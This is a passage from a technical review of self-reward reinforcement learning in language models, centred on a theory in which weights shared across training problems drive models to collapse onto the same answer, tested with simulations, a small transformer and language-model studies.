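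In their explanation, each reinforcement-learning step changes the output distribution only slightly, the pretrained model's structure directs these steps away from its strongest patterns, and rounding hides the smallest updates. To test the role of structure, they rotated or rearranged the weights in two layers without changing what the model computes. In those layers, the updates then overlapped with those of an ordinary run no more than chance would predict. This shows that updates don't favour fixed positions in a matrix. It is weaker evidence about how the model changes, because a rotated layer stores the same directions in different positions, so the overlap would fall even if training had the same effect on the model's behaviour.

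Neither paper used a self-reward in its runs, but both explanations predict similar weight changes in a self-reward loop, because it also takes small steps on the model's own samples. If that prediction is right, counting changed weights wouldn't show whether a loop is improving or collapsing.

### Activations before and after training

*PRISM* (2026) compared models' activations on the same text before and after reinforcement learning. It also examined mid-training, an extra stage on selected data between pretraining and reinforcement learning. CKA stayed above 0.998 after reinforcement learning in all three models and on all three kinds of text. Mid-training changed the activations much more. In one model, CKA at the last layer fell to about 0.63 on mathematics problems and 0.89 on web text.

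These values suggest that reinforcement learning leaves most of the geometry intact, but CKA could miss important changes. It mostly reflects the directions in which activations vary most, so a small change that strongly affects answers might barely lower it. *PRISM* also averaged the activations over each text and used the same outside texts for every version. G. and Lindsey found that the largest differences between base and tuned models appeared when the tuned model read its own responses, which *PRISM*'s texts didn't include.

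*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) studies how random or incorrect rewards affect a model internally. It concludes that they activate memorised answers and identifies the layers involved. However, it treats questions the model answers correctly only after training as leaked test questions. This makes it more likely to find memorisation, because a model could also start answering such questions correctly for other reasons, such as better formatting.

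### A comparison that changes only the reward

None of these studies compares a model's representations after self-reward training with those after training on correct labels. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) uses compressed records of the gradients to address the related question of why majority-vote training tracks training on correct answers. Similar gradients at the same weights would lead to similar first steps, but they wouldn't show that the representations stay similar after hundreds of steps, when the two models have different weights.

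A direct comparison would train the same base model several times with the same prompts and settings, changing only the reward. One run would reward correct answers, and the others would use majority vote, log-probability, a prompted self-score and random rewards. The run with random rewards would show which changes come from the training procedure itself.

Training the runs for the same number of steps wouldn't make their updates equally large. In GRPO, for example, a unanimous vote produces no update, while small differences in log-probability still produce one. Researchers could instead compare the runs when each reaches the same KL divergence from the base model. They could also compare the size of the weight changes, since two models can be equally far from the base model in their outputs but not in their weights.

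At each comparison point, every model would score the same collection of correct and incorrect answers. The researchers would measure how well log-probability ranks these answers and how well a newly trained probe ranks them. Labels would be necessary for the probe and the evaluation, but they wouldn't enter the self-reward runs. The combinations would have different meanings:

| Ranking by a new probe | Ranking by log-probability | Likely interpretation |
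|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Better | Training made existing knowledge easier to express |
| Better | Better | The activations also came to distinguish correct answers more clearly |
| Unchanged | Worse | The information remains, but the output no longer reflects it |
| Worse | Worse | The model lost information, or encodes it in a form the probe can't read |

The original probe, trained on the base model, should also be tested on the trained model. If it fails where a new probe succeeds, the information has moved to different directions. The tests should cover both fixed texts and each model's own responses, because models encode confidence differently in the two. Steering along the directions the probes find would then show whether those directions affect the answers.

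The third row is especially relevant to collapse. When Qwen3-1.7B collapsed under self-certainty training, it was impossible to tell from accuracy alone whether the model could still distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. If a probe could still separate them, further training might restore much of the lost accuracy without reteaching the mathematics.

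## Shared parameters and collapse under self-reward (October 2026)

The analyses of majority voting described so far treat each question separately, so they can't explain why a model ends up giving the same answer to every question, or why He and colleagues saw collapse with 512 training problems but not with 128. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026), a single-author preprint, attributes both to the weights that problems share. Ding derives a critical number of problems for a simplified model and confirms it in simulations, but the theory's predictions are much less accurate for a small transformer.

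### How a vote of three moves one problem

Suppose a problem has two answers, + and −, and the model gives + with probability p. Training changes the logit z = ln(p/(1 − p)), which is positive when the model prefers +. The model samples three answers and scores them with the majority-vote reward. Under REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, each rewarded + pushes z up by 1 − p and each rewarded − pushes it down by p. The update is the average over the three samples.

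Three pluses occur with probability p³ and push z up by 1 − p. Three minuses occur with probability (1 − p)³ and push it down by p. Two-to-one splits in favour of + and of − cancel exactly, because each contributes 2p²(1 − p)² in its own direction. The average push, or drift, is therefore

F = p³(1 − p) − (1 − p)³p = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

At p = 0.6 the drift is 0.048, at p = 0.4 it is −0.048, and at p = 0.99 it is 0.01. On each problem, training raises the probability of the answer that is already more likely, and does so more slowly as that probability approaches 1. The *Co-RL* equation for three-sample votes describes the same drift as a change in p, with an extra factor of √2 from GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

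For a group of problems, the slope of the drift F matters more than its value. F rises from zero at z = 0 to a maximum of 0.096 at z = ln(2 + √3), or about 1.32, and then falls. Problems with |z| below 1.32, or p between 0.21 and 0.79, are in what Ding calls the unstable window.

Two problems with logits of 0.5 and −0.5, whose drifts cancel, show why. If both logits rise by 0.1, the drifts become 0.067 and −0.047, so the average drift is positive. With logits of 2 and −2, the same rise gives drifts of 0.076 and −0.084, so the average is negative. The average drift therefore amplifies a shared shift when the model is uncertain about the problems, but opposes it when the model is confident.

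### The race between separate and shared learning

Ding's simplified model has N problems. Problem i has the logit

z_i = u_i + λv,

where u_i belongs to that problem alone, v affects every problem, and λ is the strength of the coupling. In a language model, v could stand for a preference for short answers or for a particular number.

Each training step uses a small batch of problems. The parameter u_i moves only when the batch contains problem i, so it gets on average 1/N of the training signal. The parameter v moves at every step. With a learning rate of η, the average motion is

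dz_i/dt = (η/N) · F(z_i) + ηλ² · ⟨F⟩,

where t counts steps and ⟨F⟩ is the average drift over all the problems. The coupling appears squared because it affects both how far v moves and how far the logits move with it.

Suppose half the problems start at +a and half at −a. Their drifts cancel, so ⟨F⟩ is zero and each problem sharpens separately. But random sampling soon produces a small common shift w, and ⟨F⟩ becomes approximately F′(a) · w, where F′ is the slope of the drift. Two equations then describe the race:

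da/dt = (η/N) · F(a) and dw/dt = ηλ² · F′(a) · w.

The first moves the problems out of the unstable window, more slowly when there are more problems. The second makes the common shift grow at a rate that doesn't depend on N. A larger training set therefore gives the shift more time to grow before the model's answers become confident enough to resist it.

Dividing the second equation by the first removes time. Since F′/F is the derivative of ln F, the logarithm of the total growth is

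Λ = λ²N · G, where G = ln[0.096/F(a)].

For a coupling of 0.1 and an initial confidence of a = 0.5, F(a) is 0.058 and G is 0.514. Doubling the number of problems squares the growth of the shift:

| Problems | Λ | Growth of the common shift |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.66 | 1.9 times |
| 256 | 1.3 | 3.7 times |
| 512 | 2.6 | 14 times |
| 1,024 | 5.3 | 190 times |

Once the shift is about as large as a, the preferred answer changes on problems where it had been the other one. All the problems then push v in the same direction and end with the same answer, and which answer that is depends on chance.

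### What the simulations confirm

In Ding's simulations, half of the runs collapse when Λ reaches about 2.6. With that value, the formula gives a critical size of 2.6/(0.1² × 0.514), or about 500 problems, and the simulated value was 536. The agreement is weaker evidence for the formula than it looks, because Ding fitted the 2.6 to twelve sets of simulations that include this one. Fitted separately, the sets give values from 2.1 to 3.6.

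The critical size also falls near the range in which He and colleagues saw the change, but that could be a coincidence. Nobody has measured λ in their model, and Ding chose 0.1. In simulations, lowering the coupling from 0.28 to 0.035 raised the threshold from 60 problems to 5,750.

The better evidence is that one formula fits many settings. The critical size grew roughly as 1/λ², as predicted, with a small correction for the noise that starts the shift. Increasing the batch size from 8 to 128 raised the critical size only from 355 to 765. When every problem started outside the window, none changed its answer, even with 16,384 problems and stronger coupling. A mixed population in which 30% of the problems were uncertain collapsed, but only at about 14,700 problems.

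At least in these simulations, small datasets are safe even if training doesn't stop once the votes are unanimous. GRPO stops updating at that point, while REINFORCE continues, but their critical dataset sizes were almost the same, at 548 and 536.

Two predictions are harder to match with language models. Under GRPO, the critical size rises from 548 with groups of three samples to 1,557 with groups of sixteen, whereas He and colleagues found that training collapsed sooner with larger groups. These results don't strictly conflict, because the first concerns whether training collapses and the second how quickly. The critical size also depends on the optimiser. With Adam, the usual kind of optimiser for language models, it was about nine times as large as with plain gradient descent at the same coupling.

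### Coupling in a neural network

In a real network, problems interact through all the weights, not through a single parameter v. The neural tangent kernel describes these interactions. It is a table K whose entry K_ij, the dot product of the gradients for problems i and j, measures how much a small training step on problem j moves the logit of problem i. Mobahi and colleagues' theory of kernel self-distillation used a similar table, which stayed fixed across rounds.

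Ding summarises the table with three numbers:

- **The shared coupling, k_u,** is how much a step on one problem moves the others towards the same answer. It drives collapse and takes the place of λ².
- **The protective coupling, k_s,** is how much a step on one problem makes the others more confident in the answers they already prefer. It helps all the problems leave the unstable window sooner.
- **The separate part, k_d′,** is what remains of a problem's effect on itself after subtracting the two couplings.

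The growth exponent becomes

Λ = G · N · k_u/(k_d′ + N · k_s).

Λ rises indefinitely with N unless there is protection, in which case it levels off at G · k_u/k_s. If that ceiling is below 2.6, collapse should not occur for any number of problems. For example, with k_d′ = 1, k_u = 0.01 and G = 0.514, a protective coupling of 0.001 puts the ceiling at 5.1 and roughly doubles the critical size. A coupling of 0.002 lowers the ceiling to just under 2.6, which is enough to prevent collapse.

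Simulations supported a protected range but did not match the formula's threshold near the edge of that range. At k_s = 0.0016, the formula gives a critical size of about 2,900, but only 44% of runs collapsed even with 32,768 problems. No runs collapsed with a protective coupling of 0.0025 or more.

Protection here means preserving whatever the model currently prefers, right or wrong. The theory has no separate coupling towards correct answers, which a network would need for training on one question to correct its answer to another. But *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* reports such corrections in a majority-vote run on Qwen3-4B-Base, where 13 of 66 difficult held-out problems went from a wrong majority answer to a correct one.

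### Removing and restoring the shared direction

Ding next trained a two-layer transformer to compare sums. Each input has six digits, and the answer is + if the first three add up to more than the last three. The network trained briefly on correct labels, then on majority votes alone. Ding varied the number of problems and the sampling temperature. Raising the temperature makes the same network less certain without changing the ratios between its couplings.

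The ordinary network had a strong shared coupling, between 0.4 and 0.7 of k_d′, and weak protection. Collapse became more common with more problems and higher temperatures. One network collapsed in none of six runs with 16 problems, but in all six with 512 or more. In collapsing runs, held-out accuracy fell from 82% to 50%, which is chance on this task.

A second version removed the shared direction by running the network on the input, running it again with the input's two halves swapped, and subtracting the second logit from the first. Any change that raises both logits equally then cancels out. Ding restored a shared direction in controlled doses by adding an adjustable constant to the output. The dose is the coupling this constant adds, divided by the network's original self-coupling.

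| Dose of shared coupling | Runs that collapsed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 168 |
| 0.3 | 132 of 168 |
| 1 | 167 of 168 |
| 3 | 168 of 168 |

The first row is weaker evidence than it appears. If this network answers + to an input, it must answer − to the swapped input, so it can't give the same answer to every input. It could still give the same answer throughout a small training set with few swapped pairs, but the design almost rules this out on a large random set. The swapping also builds in a correct fact about the task and strongly protects the network against collapse.

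The other rows are better evidence because the added constant changed the shared coupling and left the protective coupling almost unchanged. They show that a sufficiently strong shared direction causes collapse in a trained network, but not that one does so in language models.

### Predictions from the initial network

If the theory worked for real networks, measurements taken before training would predict which runs would collapse. Ding put each network's measured couplings and initial logits into the simplified model and simulated 24 runs. The experiment had 154 combinations of network, temperature, dose and dataset size, with six real runs for each. A prediction counted as correct if the simulated and real collapse rates were both above or both below one half.

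By this measure, 71% of the predictions were correct, though Ding points out that always predicting collapse would have been correct 73% of the time. The simulation ranked runs by risk fairly well. About 87% of the time, a randomly chosen run that collapsed had a higher predicted risk than one that didn't. But 28 of the 110 correct predictions were for networks with the shared direction removed, where the design nearly guarantees the result. Without those networks, the simulation was correct in 65% of combinations, while always predicting collapse would have been correct in about 89%.

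The simulation wrongly predicted stability in 43 combinations where the network usually collapsed, and made the opposite error in only one. The clearest failure involved an ordinary network that had trained on labels for 120 steps. At temperature 1, almost all of its problems were outside the unstable window, and G was zero to three decimal places. The theory therefore predicted practically no growth of a common shift, yet 17 of the network's 42 runs collapsed. This also contradicts the simplified model's result that confident problems never collapse.

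### How learning erodes the protection

The errors arise partly because the couplings depend on the network's gradients, which change as it learns new features. In one network with swapped inputs and a dose of 0.3, the protective coupling fell from 0.42 k_d′ to 0.07 k_d′ during the first pass through the data. The shared coupling only halved, so the ceiling on Λ roughly tripled. The network's initial features spread confidence across problems, but training on its own votes quickly weakened that effect.

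However, if G keeps its initial value of 0.18, even the tripled ceiling is only about 0.6, far below the 2.6 that collapse requires in the simplified model. Erosion explains why the initial measurements understate the risk, but not by how much.

In another network, the effect of a training step on its own problem grew 28-fold in one pass and more than 100-fold in four. Steps that large violate the assumption that each step changes the network only slightly. The preprint reports one run per case and doesn't derive the changes from the training rule.

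Changes in the couplings don't explain the 17 unexpected collapses either. In the run Ding tracked for that network, the shared coupling fell from 0.41 to 0.25 of k_d′ over eight passes, which should have made collapse less likely. Ding suggests two other causes without separating them: small training sets can start with noticeably unbalanced answers, and the network has other directions that move many problems at once.

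### Why balanced answers can still be wrong

Those other directions also cause the remedy that Ding tested to fail. The remedy adds a bonus of β times the entropy of the answers pooled over a batch. The model can still become certain of its answer to each problem, but the bonus falls if it gives the same answer to too many problems. In the theory, a β above one half always stops the common shift from growing. In simulations of the simplified model, it prevented collapse and left accuracy at 78%, about the same as with separate sharpening.

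On the ordinary transformer, the bonus prevented uniform answers as predicted. Seven of eight runs collapsed without it, two of eight at β = 0.25, and none of 24 at 0.5 or above. Held-out accuracy still fell to about 50%. The network gave confident answers, about half + and half −, that were almost unrelated to which sum was larger. None of the simple input features Ding tried matched its answers more than 58% of the time.

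The kernel may explain this. Its strongest pattern moves all the logits the same way and has an eigenvalue of about 14,500. The next patterns, with eigenvalues of 5,100, 2,500 and 2,300, move some problems towards + and others towards −, so the pooled answers stay balanced and the bonus doesn't affect these patterns. Once the bonus suppresses the strongest pattern, the next one can grow in the same way. A complete remedy would have to suppress every strong pattern that doesn't match the network's current preferences.

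Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, add a bonus for rare answers, applied separately to each problem. In majority-vote training on 128 MATH problems, the bonus kept the model from settling on one answer for individual problems. At least one of 32 samples was correct on 71% of the problems with the bonus and 56% without it, but single answers were correct 37% of the time with the bonus and 48% without it. They also prove that, for one isolated problem, a bonus that treats all answers alike can't change which answer leads, so it can keep a correct minority answer available, but something else has to select that answer.

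### Evidence from language models

There appears to be no published replication of Ding's results yet. Hwang and Hwang cite the preprint as concurrent work on a coupling that their theory leaves out, and one of their experiments shows its effect. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 64 questions with ten options each, using a small set of added weights that all the questions shared. Most questions ended on the same letter, whereas independent questions would each have settled on the option that was initially most likely. This happened with fewer questions than the number He and colleagues found safe, which is plausible under the theory because every question uses the same ten letters, so the coupling should be strong. But Hwang and Hwang didn't vary the number of questions to look for a threshold.

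Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in free-form mathematics in *Don't Peek at the Answer*. Under majority-vote training, models eventually gave the same final answer to every problem in a batch. The probabilities of the tokens inside the answer box changed much faster than those of the reasoning tokens. When Ye and colleagues excluded the answer tokens from the update, training stayed stable for ten passes through the data. It was also stable when those tokens had a quarter of their normal influence, but half led to a gradual decline and three quarters to rapid collapse.

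This resembles how the transformer responded to different amounts of shared coupling. Answer tokens are a likely place for a shared direction, since a model can make "12" more probable after any derivation. But excluding them also stops each question from directly reinforcing its own answer, so the experiment affects both that reinforcement and the shared direction competing with it.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* comes closest to measuring the coupling between questions. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a step on a question's own gradient changed its output only 1.7 to 1.9 times as much as a step on another question's gradient. At batch sizes of 64 to 128, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in its output. The coupling is therefore strong, but these figures don't separate its shared part from its protective part.

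The same paper found that the errors from wrong votes had almost no direction in common across questions. This can still fit the theory, because in a balanced population the common shift also starts tiny and grows only later. Over nine training steps, the errors accumulated slightly faster than random ones would. The runs were too short to show whether this growth would have led to collapse.

### What a test in a language model would measure

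Ding proposes measuring the average slope of the drift and the two couplings in a small pretrained model, then checking whether they predict the critical number of problems. Hwang and Hwang's multiple-choice setup would suit a first version because researchers can read the probability of each letter directly from the model, while the probability of a free-form answer requires summing over many derivations. They would predict the critical number from measurements taken before self-reward training, then train the model on sets of, for example, 16 to 2,048 questions, using several random seeds. Repeating the measurements during training would show whether the protective coupling erodes in this model too.

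The test should also change the shared coupling and as little else as possible, for example by removing from each update the component that makes the same letter more probable on every question. If the theory is right, the threshold should move by the predicted amount. Always predicting collapse did very well on the transformer, so the sizes tested should produce enough stable runs for a useful prediction to beat that rule.

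Accuracy alone wouldn't identify the cause of a failure. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment in which Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct became almost perfectly consistent on a set of competition problems while its accuracy fell to zero. Its majority answers had been wrong nearly from the start, so ordinary sharpening on each problem could explain the result without any shared direction. Researchers would therefore need to record which answer the model preferred for each question at the start, whether that preference changed, and how many different answers remained across the set. Wrong answers that never changed would indicate separate sharpening, while convergence on one letter would indicate the shared shift. If the letters stayed evenly distributed but many correct preferences became wrong, the cause could be the kind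 of balanced pattern that the entropy bonus failed to prevent.
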